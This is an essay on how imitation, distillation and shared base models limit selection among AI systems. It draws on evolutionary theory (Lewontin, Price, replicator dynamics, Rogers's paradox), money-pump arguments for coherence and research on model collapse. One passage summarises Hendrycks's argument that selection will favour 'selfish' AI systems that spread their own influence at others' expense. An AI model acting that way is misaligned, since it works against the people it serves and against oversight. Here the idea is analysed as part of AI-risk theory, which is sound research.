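# Imitation, distillation and shared base models as limits on selection among AI systems

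## What selection needs and how AI developers copy one another

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) base much of their work on one another's. They reuse published designs, train new models on the outputs of older ones, and adapt a few large models that other organizations have released. Some writers expect competition to leave mostly coherent AI systems, roughly those whose choices do not work against each other, because incoherent systems waste resources and lose out. This forecast assumes that the competing systems differ, and copying may make them too similar for competition to weed out the incoherent ones.

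In evolutionary biology, selection is a change in how common traits are, caused by some variants lasting longer or leaving more copies than others. Variation means differences between systems in a trait that can pass from one system to the next.

### The three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which are the usual statement of what selection needs: individuals in a population differ, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. He also didn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

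Lewontin's third principle is slightly too strict because fitness itself need not pass from parent to offspring, as the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on success from then on. The later, cleaner version, which Lewontin also adopted, requires that variants differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that variants spread at different rates.

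Lewontin described an experiment in which all three conditions hold in a test tube. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, then added an RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes occasionally produced variants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant one every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a half-and-half mixture becomes about four-fifths resistant in eight minutes. Without the chemical, both molecules doubled every minute, so their proportions would not change. The variants would still differ and pass on their differences, but there would be no selection between them.

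The starting mixture matters too. If one molecule in a million is resistant, the resistant type needs roughly 78 minutes to reach half the population. If there are none, it can't spread until a copying mistake produces one. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, similarly prove that in a mathematical population whose members inherit fixed behaviours, adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare. This dependence on the starting share disappears in the Lamarckian process they use for comparison, in which individuals pass on what they learn during their lives. An AI laboratory that carries the lessons of one model into the next looks more like the Lamarckian case.

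Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems will meet the conditions for selection. AI agents can differ in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan, and users will adapt them to different jobs. He defined inheritance broadly, requiring only that each generation copy, learn from or be influenced by an earlier one. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. A system's fitness is how widely it propagates, and Hendrycks expected accurate, efficient and adaptable agents to propagate more.

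In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) observe that companies already base their next models on their most successful current ones, and that rivals imitate those models. This imitation counts as inheritance, because the imitator's next system resembles the successful one. But it also makes the rivals more alike, which reduces the variation that selection needs.

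A further difficulty is that heredity, in Godfrey-Smith's account, requires parent and offspring to be more similar than randomly chosen members of different generations. If every laboratory's next model borrowed equally from every laboratory's last one, a new model would resemble its own predecessor no more than a competitor's, and the heredity condition would fail even though everyone was copying. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a related point against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They treat Lewontin's conditions as minimal ones that a process can satisfy to varying degrees, and they argue that when developers share improvements freely across lines of descent, those lines tangle and natural selection "loses traction".

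Boudry and Friederich also stress that people direct the process, which makes it resemble the breeding of domestic animals, and a breeder may well want docility. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that humans, at least at first, decide which systems get computing resources and so which lines grow. Human direction changes which traits spread, but it doesn't rule out selection. Godfrey-Smith sees no important theoretical divide between natural and artificial selection, and a purchasing manager who prefers one model to another is part of that model's environment.

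Researchers disagree about how far AI already meets the conditions for Darwinian evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels conclude that systems meeting every criterion for genuine Darwinian evolution "may soon" arise, which implies that none exist yet. Hendrycks's weaker claim, that the three conditions hold in some form, is easier to accept but less informative, because a population can meet them so weakly that selection hardly changes it.

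### What competes and what spreads

Arguments about selection among AI systems are often inconsistent about what is being selected. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats whole trained models and the lines of models that descend from them as the units of selection. On this account, a training run, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its errors, is development, like the growth of an organism. Selection begins only when people keep, copy or abandon the finished model.

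The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which produce copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with their environment as single units and so affect which replicators multiply. A model is an interactor when a customer compares it with another and keeps the better one. A training method is more like a replicator, since it can spread between laboratories even if no model is transferred.

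Two larger units, the lineage and the company, also matter. A lineage is a base model (a large model, trained on broad data, that others adapt) and everything developers have fine-tuned, merged or distilled from it. A lineage grows when developers build on it. A company wins customers, raises money or goes bankrupt, and it can survive while replacing every model it sells.

What succeeds at one of these levels can fail at another. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* multiplies faster than the normal particle inside cells, but a fungus containing only the mutant dies. Similarly, a training method could spread to every laboratory because it raises test scores, and still harm the companies that adopt it if customers dislike the result. A company's failure is therefore weak evidence about its models, because the company may have run out of money even though its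 product was more coherent than its competitors' products.

### Coherence and the money pump

Coherence means having choices that fit one consistent set of preferences and beliefs, as if the agent were maximizing expected utility. To compute an option's expected utility, multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent values it) by the outcome's probability, and add up the results:

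EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summing over the possible outcomes o of option X.

An agent is coherent if some assignment of utilities makes it prefer X to Y exactly when EU(X) is larger than EU(Y).

The best-known argument for coherence is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of the subject, opens with a professor and three job contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because each higher rank means only slightly less pay, but prefers C to A because the pay gap between them is large. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. No utilities fit these preferences,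 since they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

A professor who foresees the whole scheme can escape this version. The last swap would lead back to A with less money, which is worse than C, so the professor stops at C. But the dean can reorder the offers. He first asks for a small payment to settle on A. If the professor declines, the dean will offer B, and if the professor declines that too, he will offer C. Reasoning backwards, the professor would take C over A at the last offer, so the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and the professor would choose B. The first offer is then a choice between paying for A and ending up with B. Foresight therefore leads the professor to pay for A, a contract already in hand.

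An agent with exploitable preferences will not necessarily change them. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), AI Impacts argues that to reform itself, an agent must detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to care, treat the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to alter its own preferences. A developer could also change the agent's preferences from outside. Selection would not require the agent to meet any of these conditions, provided that customers noticed the losses and switched to another system. AI Impacts thinks the pressure toward coherence is real but may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

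Coherence is also easy to confuse with having goals in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, such as one that ranks that history highest. *Money-Pump Arguments* meets the same problem in another form. If outcomes can be described in as much detail as one likes, "A" and "A when B was on offer" become different outcomes, and every apparent cycle in preferences disappears. Anyone measuring coherence in an AI system must therefore decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same.

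### Three kinds of copying

A laboratory that reuses an architecture or a training method copies a recipe but still trains its own weights. The architecture is the layout of a neural network, and the weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the network produces. Dalla Riva gives three examples that have spread across laboratories: attention, which lets a model draw on the relevant parts of a text as it processes each word; mixture of experts, in which only some parts of a network run for a given input; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. Dalla Riva compares this spread to horizontal transfer in biology, where a trait passes between contemporaries, as when bacteria exchange genes. How similar the laboratories' models turn out depends on how much else they share, above all the data.

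Distillation copies the behaviour of one model, the teacher, by training another, the student, to reproduce its answers. The student may have a different architecture and far fewer weights. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, and can in principle distil a rival's model by putting questions to it as any customer would. The student picks up at least the behaviour that those questions drew out. The match is seldom exact, and Dalla Riva counts the noise in distillation among the sources of mutation.

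Fine-tuning a shared base model copies its weights. The developer starts from a finished model and adjusts it with further training, usually a small amount compared with what went into the original. Anything this training doesn't change carries over, including flaws. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees that connect fine-tuned models to their parents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. Models in these trees inherit traits from their parents, but the traits drift. Licences tend to move from restrictive commercial terms toward permissive or copyleft ones, and models that worked in many languages tend toward English only.

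Developers can combine these forms of copying. A company might use a published training method to fine-tune an open base model on answers from another firm's system. The resulting model inherits weights from one lineage and behaviour from another, so a family tree that records only weights will miss the second lineage.

### Four views of what copying does

One view is that copying helps coherence spread, because a winning trait spreads faster when rivals adopt the winner's design than when the winner has to drive them out of business. The opposing view is that copying removes the variation selection needs and ends in a monoculture, in which many deployed systems share one or a few base models, designs or data sources. A third view is that developers copy systems that appear successful, and because apparent success reflects luck, resources and reputation as well as merit, they copy those systems'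 faults along with their strengths. A fourth is that training matters more than copying between developers, because the optimization inside each laboratory shapes how coherent a system is before any rival or customer sees it.

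## The view that competition rewards coherence and copying spreads it

An AI system that works against itself wastes money, as when a purchasing agent pays to change suppliers and then pays to change back. An owner who notices the waste will repair or replace the system. If other companies copy the replacement, the better design can take over the market without any company going bankrupt.

### Three routes to coherence

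A mathematical argument about preferences can change an AI system only if something in the world responds to it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this could happen. An agent may have reason to reform its own preferences. Its makers may have reason to prefer coherent systems, whether they design them by hand or keep whichever ones succeed. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones.

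Her example of self-reform is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership because that includes morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, then its own preference for money over nothing gives it a reason to change.

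Makers can have a reason to change an AI even when the AI has no reason to change itself. Grace imagines someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, since it can treat a red ball on Tuesday and one on Wednesday as different goods. But the owner and the AI together have wasted money, so the owner has a reason to change the AI.

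Grace worked out only the self-reform route. She expected the other two to be similar but said she hadn't thought them through. This leaves a gap because an argument about markets depends mostly on the third route, competition. *Agency and Coherence*, a short and openly speculative online post, sketches how that route might work. It describes an imaginary population of replicators, each with random reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some cycle through the same situations. Others never undo their own work, so they more often reach situations that help them multiply. As these coherent replicators become common, the penalty for incoherence rises, because they actively look for incoherent replicators to exploit, whereas a lifeless environment exploits incoherence only by chance.

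### Imitation in Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks counted imitation as a form of inheritance and gave web browsers as an example. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's technology thus spread beyond Google's own product, and Microsoft survived without its old design.

Hendrycks expected selfishness to spread, meaning behaviour that propagates a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Coherence enters his argument less directly, because he expected people to copy the systems that seem most effective at achieving their goals, and a system that keeps undoing its own work is less effective. But a coherent agent can still want something that nobody will pay for, and he did not expect competition to favour every coherent agent. He argued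 that an AI devoted to making paperclips would do badly among competitors without such an obsession.

Hendrycks treated the existence of selection as settled and its strength as an open question. He wrote that selection will be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if economic or international competition is fierce. In his view, anyone who expects weak selection would have to show that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents, and that there will be little competition. The equation for how designs spread shows that a sceptic does not need to establish all three.

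### Firms and states that copy the successful

Economists made a version of this argument decades ago. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) pointed out that a firm facing an uncertain future can't choose the action with the highest profit, because each action could lead to many different profits. He argued that market selection doesn't depend on firms solving this problem, because the firms that make money survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Alchian compared firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be after a while, even though none of them chose it for its petrol stations.

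In Alchian's account, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms copy features that successful firms share. They often copy badly, and some of their mistakes are improvements, so imitation also produces some new variation. But a firm only has to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, and a wasteful firm can last for years if its competitors are just as wasteful.

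Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew the stronger conclusion that economists can treat firms as if they maximized returns, even if habit or chance drives their decisions. He argued that a firm prospers and expands if its decisions happen to match those of a well-informed maximizer, and otherwise loses resources and needs outside help to stay in business. His argument relies more on growth than on imitation, but imitation fits it, since a firm that copies a profitable competitor can behave like a maximizer without doing the calculations itself.

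*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* applies similar reasoning to AI. It suggests that if a machine intelligence's choices are circular only in ways too hard for people to detect, people may as well think of it as having a coherent preference ordering. This claim is weaker than Friedman's because it concerns what human observers can see and leaves open whether competition has removed the circular choices.

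Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) applied the argument to states. The theory doesn't require every government to be rational. If some states do relatively well, others will emulate them or fall behind, so competition makes the competitors more alike. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, for example, other powers copied its general staff. Waltz also noted that states disappear far less often than firms. When competitors rarely disappear, successful traits have to spread mostly through imitation, whereas in biology they spread through the elimination of less successful competitors. Imitation would matter in the same way for AI if a handful of large developers all stayed in business and kept changing their designs.

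These theories explain how behaviour that looks like maximization could spread among people who aren't trying to maximize. Whether real firms and states behaved this way is a historical question. None of the theories predicts how quickly a better design should spread or specifies exactly what kind of copying is needed.

### From copying to the replicator equation

Schlag (1998) answered the second of these questions in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* He considered people who choose repeatedly between actions with uncertain payoffs. Each can observe what one other person did and earned, and can then switch. Schlag looked for rules that would never lower the population's average expected payoff, whatever the actions paid. He recommended ignoring anyone who did worse, and copying anyone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

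Switching in proportion to the payoff difference matters because payoffs depend partly on luck. Suppose a safe design always yields 0.5, while a risky one yields 0.6 seven times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.42. If developers copy whoever did better, 70% of developers with the safe design will switch after looking at one with the risky design, but only 30% will switch in the other direction, so the worse design spreads. Under Schlag's rule, with the switching probability equal to the payoff difference, a developer with the safe design switches with an average probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and one with the risky design with 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The net movement toward the safe design is 0.08, which equals the difference between the average payoffs.

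The equation for a whole population follows in a few steps. Let x_i be the share of developers using design i, and let u_i be that design's average payoff per period, on a scale where no two payoffs differ by more than 1. In each period every developer looks at one other, picked at random, and follows Schlag's rule. Users of i and users of j meet in proportion to x_i × x_j, and the net share that moves from j to i is x_i x_j (u_i − u_j). If j pays more, this number is negative and developers move the other way. Adding up over all designs j gives

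dx_i/dt = Σ x_i x_j (u_i − u_j) = x_i (u_i − ū),

where ū is the average payoff across the population. This is the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. Schlag showed that a large population of such imitators stays close to a version of it over any fixed stretch of time.

Dividing by x_i turns the left side into the growth rate of the design's share, d/dt ln x_i = u_i − ū. Subtracting the same expression for design j removes the average:

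d/dt ln(x_i/x_j) = u_i − u_j.

Changes in the ratio between two designs' shares therefore depend only on the gap between their payoffs. A design is strictly dominated if some other design has a higher payoff whatever everyone else is using. Its share relative to the better design then shrinks toward zero, provided somebody was using the better one at the start.

With a payoff gap of 0.1 per period, the ratio falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 10 periods. A worse design that starts with half the market has 27% after 10 periods and less than 1% after 50. If the better design starts with only one developer in a thousand, it needs about 69 periods to reach half.

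The length of a period depends on how often developers compare themselves with others. If they do this monthly, those 69 periods take less than six years. If a design could become less common only when a company failed, the same change might take many decades. This difference in speed is the strongest reason to think that copying helps coherence spread.

The equation also shows what is wrong with the bar that Hendrycks set for sceptics. With only two designs, the better one's share x grows at the rate

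dx/dt = r × x(1 − x) × g,

where r measures how often developers compare and copy, and g is the payoff gap. These three factors correspond roughly to his speed of adaptation, variety of agents and intensity of competition. Because they multiply, any one of them can make selection weak when it is close to zero. When 99% of developers already use one design, x(1 − x) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at an even split, so the share changes about 25 times more slowly. Successful copying itself pushes the population toward that point, which is where the view that copying uses up variation begins.

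The result depends on developers copying what succeeds, and it would change if they preferred whatever is already common. It also depends on the benefits of coherence outweighing its drawbacks. A comment on *Agency and Coherence* compares a coherent agent that needs one unit of time per step with a slightly faster agent that needs 0.99 units but acts incoherently on 1% of its steps. If a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins more often than not on tasks of up to 68 steps, because its chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake is 0.99^68, or about 50.5%. At 69 steps the chance drops just below half. Competition could therefore favour the less coherent system when tasks are short, though it would favour the more coherent one when they are long.

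### What competition between model lineages favours

The replicator equation predicts which designs spread once their payoffs are known, but it doesn't specify what determines a language model's payoff. Dalla Riva answered this for one trait, a model's ability to tell situations apart. If a model treats two situations as the same, it makes the same predictions in both. Dalla Riva proved that the lowest error such a model can achieve equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the text plus a penalty for merging situations that are distinct in the training data. The penalty is zero only if the model merges no such situations.

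To get from one model to a population, Dalla Riva assumed that successor models inherit their parents' distinctions, apart from occasional mutations, and that better performance makes a model proportionally more likely to become a parent. Dalla Riva also assumed that a model's success does not depend on which other models are around, and that the tasks stay roughly the same. Under these conditions the population follows a replicator equation with mutation added, and competition favours lineages that preserve the distinctions their tasks reward. The population can still get stuck, because it reaches only the best version available through mutation. Schlag's imitation rule gives one reason why success might lead to proportionally more descendants.

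Dalla Riva showed this process in a small experiment, training miniature language models on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and varying how much of the code kept its brackets. The test was whether a model predicted properly bracketed code better than code with the brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets scored −0.002, those trained with brackets in a tenth of the code scored 0.46, and those trained with brackets in all of it scored 0.78. When models that did well on the test were more likely to become parents, the average share of bracketed code in the training data rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. No model received labels for correct bracketing, so selection on test results had changed the training data.

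The experiment built in the conditions the theory requires, which Dalla Riva considered more plausible in small laboratory populations than in commercial markets. Distillation and borrowed architectures are compatible with the theory because they can speed up the search without changing where it ends up. The result would break down if tasks changed rapidly, if engineers changed a model's objective, or if the better of two models became the worse one when facing different rivals.

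Even if all the conditions held, the result would fall short of coherence. The professor in the money pump can tell the three job contracts apart and knows the rank and salary of each, yet still pays for a series of swaps that ends with the original contract. Telling situations apart requires accurate beliefs, but coherence also requires choices that fit together. Competition would favour coherent choices only if the tasks rewarded them. A chatbot that people judge one answer at a time may never face two choices that conflict, whereas an agent that manages a budget for a year will face many.

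### Whether a pressure is enough

The best-known objection to the whole argument comes from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Shah argues that because any behaviour fits some utility function, maximizing expected utility does not imply pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. In the version Grace discusses, even a creature twitching on the ground counts as a maximizer.

Grace replied that coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. She also argued that coherence depends on what an agent wants as well as what it does. She compared two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second is likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument. An agent with conflicting preferences will similarly tend to resolve them in the simplest way. If it is indifferent to trading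 anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. It then wants much the same things as before but wastes less in getting them.

Competition makes this reply easier to defend, because competing systems are judged by their results. A customer whose assistant has wasted the budget will be dissatisfied even if some unusual utility function would justify the spending.

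In the discussion under Grace's post, Shah said he had meant to dispute an earlier step, the claim that anything intelligent must care about something. He questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything. But he agreed that the argument makes sense for agents that already have goals in a weak sense, although neither he nor Grace knew how strong the pressure toward coherence would be. They therefore disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. A company that sells agents to carry out tasks is also trying to give them the weak goals that the argument assumes.

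Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a different problem in the same discussion. He argued that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a maximizer of expected utility, and compared the idea to health points in a video game. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design a liver with as many of them as possible would go badly wrong. This is a practical difficulty for an argument about selection, since researchers can't check whether a trait is spreading unless they can measure it. Wasted money is easier to measure than coherence and closer to what customers care about.

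The most serious objection to the competition argument comes from *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023). Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that agents that don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose strategies that leave them worse off by their own standards. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none establishes this. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, tries to state the missing theorem precisely and claims to prove it false in general.

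Thornley's main example concerns completeness, the requirement that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between the two would prefer the egg with the extra dollar. A person who lacks a preference might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the same egg minus a dollar, and end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this loss by following a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option they already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Given some assumptions, including that the agent knows which trades are coming, Thornley showed that this policy never requires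 the agent to act against its preferences.

An agent like this can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, yet it loses nothing in these trades. As far as money pumps are concerned, its payoff in the replicator equation would equal a coherent competitor's, so the ratio of their population shares would stay the same even if copying were faster.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, was less sure about completeness and suspected that the argument for it succeeds when the aim is only to predict behaviour. He instead found a gap in the requirement of continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. The agent does not suffer a guaranteed loss, because it gets a real reduction in risk for its penny, though the choice may look foolish. A competitor that keeps the penny would have only a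 tiny advantage.

A weaker version of Grace's reply withstands these criticisms. She claimed only a tendency, so the absence of a theorem doesn't refute her, and agents that actually trade in circles still lose money to those that don't. But Thornley's example shows that competition can remove this waste without turning every system into a maximizer of expected utility. A comment on *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a post sceptical of such maximizers, describes a similar outcome, in which the different influences on an agent's behaviour stop interfering with each other but never merge into a single goal.

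Humans are some evidence that the pressure is weak. Grace pointed out that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not made people coherent. In the Allais paradox, for instance, many people choose between lotteries in a way that no utility function fits. She did not consider this decisive, because well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans just as long to evolve, and because seeming inconsistent may sometimes have been an evolutionary advantage.

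## The view that copying uses up the variation selection needs

Copying can spread a better design only while developers use different designs, and each developer that copies it reduces those differences. AI developers may therefore copy one another so much that competition has few differences left to select among. Their systems would then stay about as coherent as the few models they descend from. How serious this is depends on how fast copying removes differences and how fast new ones appear.

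### The Price equation

Around 1970, George Price devised an equation that separates the part of a population's change that comes from selection from the part that doesn't. Let z be a system's coherence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let w be its fitness, here the number of systems in the next round that descend from it. In the form given by Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, the change in average coherence from one round to the next is

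Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

A bar marks an average over the population. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and coherence, which is the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive when more coherent systems leave more descendants, so the first term is the change due to selection. In the second term, Δz is the difference in coherence between a system and its descendants, and E(w Δz) averages that difference, giving more weight to systems with more descendants. This term covers all change apart from selection, including training, redesign and copying mistakes.

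The equation follows from the definitions. Each system contributes w descendants with an average coherence of z + Δz, so the next round's average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, and subtracting z̄ leaves the two terms. Nowak and Highfield criticized the equation as "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Frank accepts that it is an identity and values it for separating selection from other causes of change. But it covers only one round, and predicting the next ten requires further assumptions about how fitness and coherence will change.

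If fitness (w) rises linearly with coherence (z), their covariance equals the slope times Var(z), the variance of coherence (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose w = 1 + 0.5z, and half the systems have coherence 0.2 and half 0.8. Average coherence is 0.5, average fitness is 1.25 and the variance is 0.09, so selection raises average coherence by 0.5 × 0.09 / 1.25 = 0.036 per round. Suppose instead that all the systems derive from two base models, or from one, and share their base model's coherence.

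| Coherence of the systems | Variance | Change due to selection, per round | Highest average selection can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.2, half 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.8 |
| Half 0.45, half 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| All 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Coherence gives the same advantage in all three populations, and they start from the same average coherence. Yet selection is 36 times slower in the population with two similar base models than in the first. Stronger competition would make the slope steeper, but it couldn't raise the limit in the last column. If every customer dropped the worse of the two base models, average coherence would rise by 0.05 and then stop rising.

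When a developer abandons its own design for a rival's, its next system counts as a descendant of the rival's. Quick imitation therefore strengthens selection at first, because it increases the difference in fitness between good and bad designs. But it also leaves less variance among designs for the next round, so the faster developers copy, the sooner selection has little left to act on.

Partial copying can weaken selection even sooner. Suppose each new system in the first population ends up halfway between its parent and the old population average, because its developer borrowed from everyone. Selection still contributes 0.036, but the second term is now −0.018, so half the gain is lost. The second term is negative because the more coherent parents have more descendants, and those descendants fall back toward the average. The variance also drops to a quarter of what it would have been,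 which slows the next round of selection. If new systems went all the way to the old average, the second term would cancel the effect of selection, as happens when every laboratory borrows equally from every other.

### Why imitation cannot restore a lost design

In the replicator equation, a design with no users never gains any, however well it would perform, because developers who look only at what others do and earn will never find it.

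Good designs can also disappear by chance while they are still rare. Imagine ten developers, each of which picks one of the ten at random every round (possibly itself) and adopts that developer's design. A design with a single user has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of vanishing in the first round. Making the design 20% more likely to be picked reduces the risk only to about 29%. A large population would protect the design better, because after the first few copies its advantage would outweigh bad luck.

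AI developers, unlike animals, keep records, so a laboratory could revive an abandoned design from an old paper or a stored set of weights. But it would be experimenting, since it would have no successful user of the design to follow. Variation therefore depends on somebody being willing to try what others aren't doing, and easy imitation reduces the reward for that.

### Rogers's paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) studied this problem with an imaginary species he called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which behaviour suits the environment, which takes effort. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes less effort but may give them outdated information.

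An explorer's payoff, above what it would get by acting blindly, is b(1 − c), where b is the benefit of behaving correctly and c is the fraction of it that exploring uses up. If copying is free, an imitator's average payoff is

b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)),

where p is the share of imitators and u is the chance that the environment gets reshuffled in a given generation. The formula adds up the chances that the imitated behaviour goes back to an explorer one, two or more generations ago and that nothing has changed since.

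With b = 1, c = 0.5 and u = 0.2, explorers always get 0.5. A rare imitator gets 0.8, because nearly everyone it could copy has just explored. Imitation therefore spreads, but as it does, more imitators copy other imitators and their information gets older. The two payoffs are equal when three-quarters of the population imitates, and everyone then gets 0.5, the same as if nobody could imitate. Rogers's result became known as a paradox because a way of learning that takes less effort spreads through the population and leaves it no better off.

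In the example, a quarter of the population still explores, because exploring becomes relatively more rewarding as it becomes rarer. The paradox therefore doesn't show that imitation drives out all exploration, and a market with some exploring laboratories and many imitators could settle into a similar balance. The result also depends on a changing environment, because if nothing ever changed, old information would stay correct and free copying would be a pure gain. Snerdwumps also copy at random, whereas Schlag's developers look at results before they copy.

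Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people in a world that changed 1% of the time, with and without an AI system that learned from the whole population and that anyone could consult without penalty. People who behaved correctly had a 93% chance of surviving each step, compared with 85% for the rest. The population's average understanding of its world settled at 0.58 both with and without the AI. Reducing the penalty for using the AI relative to other ways of learning didn't change that, and neither did blocking access whenever people would have done better on their own.

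The average did rise if people checked the AI's answer and explored for themselves when it was wrong. It also rose if the AI explored reliably and with few resources, although an AI that explored with few resources but did it badly could make matters worse. These results come from an abstract model with a single AI system, and Collins and colleagues describe their agents as highly simplistic. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extended the simulation to several AI systems. Without guidance, the population again levelled off at about 0.578, but matching learners with particular agents raised the result considerably. That remedy requires AI systems that differ from one another, so it would not work in a monoculture.

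AI laboratories test borrowed methods before adopting them, which is equivalent to checking an answer, so Rogers's equilibrium is probably too pessimistic about them. But testing can only filter designs that someone has already produced.

### Training on the outputs of other models

Distillation and synthetic data can also make variety disappear within a single line of models. Shumailov and colleagues brought this problem, now called model collapse, to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. When each generation of a model learned from the output of the one before, rare patterns disappeared first and the models drifted toward their most common behaviour. Even in that early work, models trained with 10% of the original data retained showed only minor damage.

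According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a language model trained repeatedly on only its own output eventually puts all its probability on one outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting probability, so an outcome that began at 1% has a 1% chance. This is drift, the random loss of variants in a finite population. It differs from selection because merit has no effect on which variant survives.

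Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, worked out the consequences using population genetics. He represented a model's knowledge as a set of items, each with a probability, where an item could be a fact, a skill or a way of behaving. To make the next generation, the simulation draws n samples from the parent and fits the child to them. Diversity, H, is the chance that two items drawn at random from a model differ. Two draws from the child go back to the same one of the n samples with probability 1/n, and in that case they can't differ. Diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each generation, and after t generations its expected value is

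H_t = H_0(1 − 1/n)^t.

Here n is the number of training examples a single learner receives, not the number of developers in the market. Diversity takes about 138 generations to halve with 200 examples per generation and about 690,000 with a million, so this overall decline is negligible for ordinary training sets.

Rare items disappear much faster than overall diversity declines. With a training sample of n = 200 items, an item that makes up one part in a thousand of the parent's output is missing from the child's sample about 82% of the time, while overall diversity falls by only half a percent. If a teacher's outputs rarely showed careful, consistent decision-making, a small distillation set could contain no examples of it, even though the student seemed as varied as its teacher.

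Fresh real data counteracts drift. If each generation also receives m real samples, and m is much smaller than n, diversity settles near 2m/(2m + 1) of the diversity in the source. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of it and ten preserve about 95%, regardless of how large n is, so the effect depends on the number of real samples rather than their share of the training set. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from becoming too uniform.

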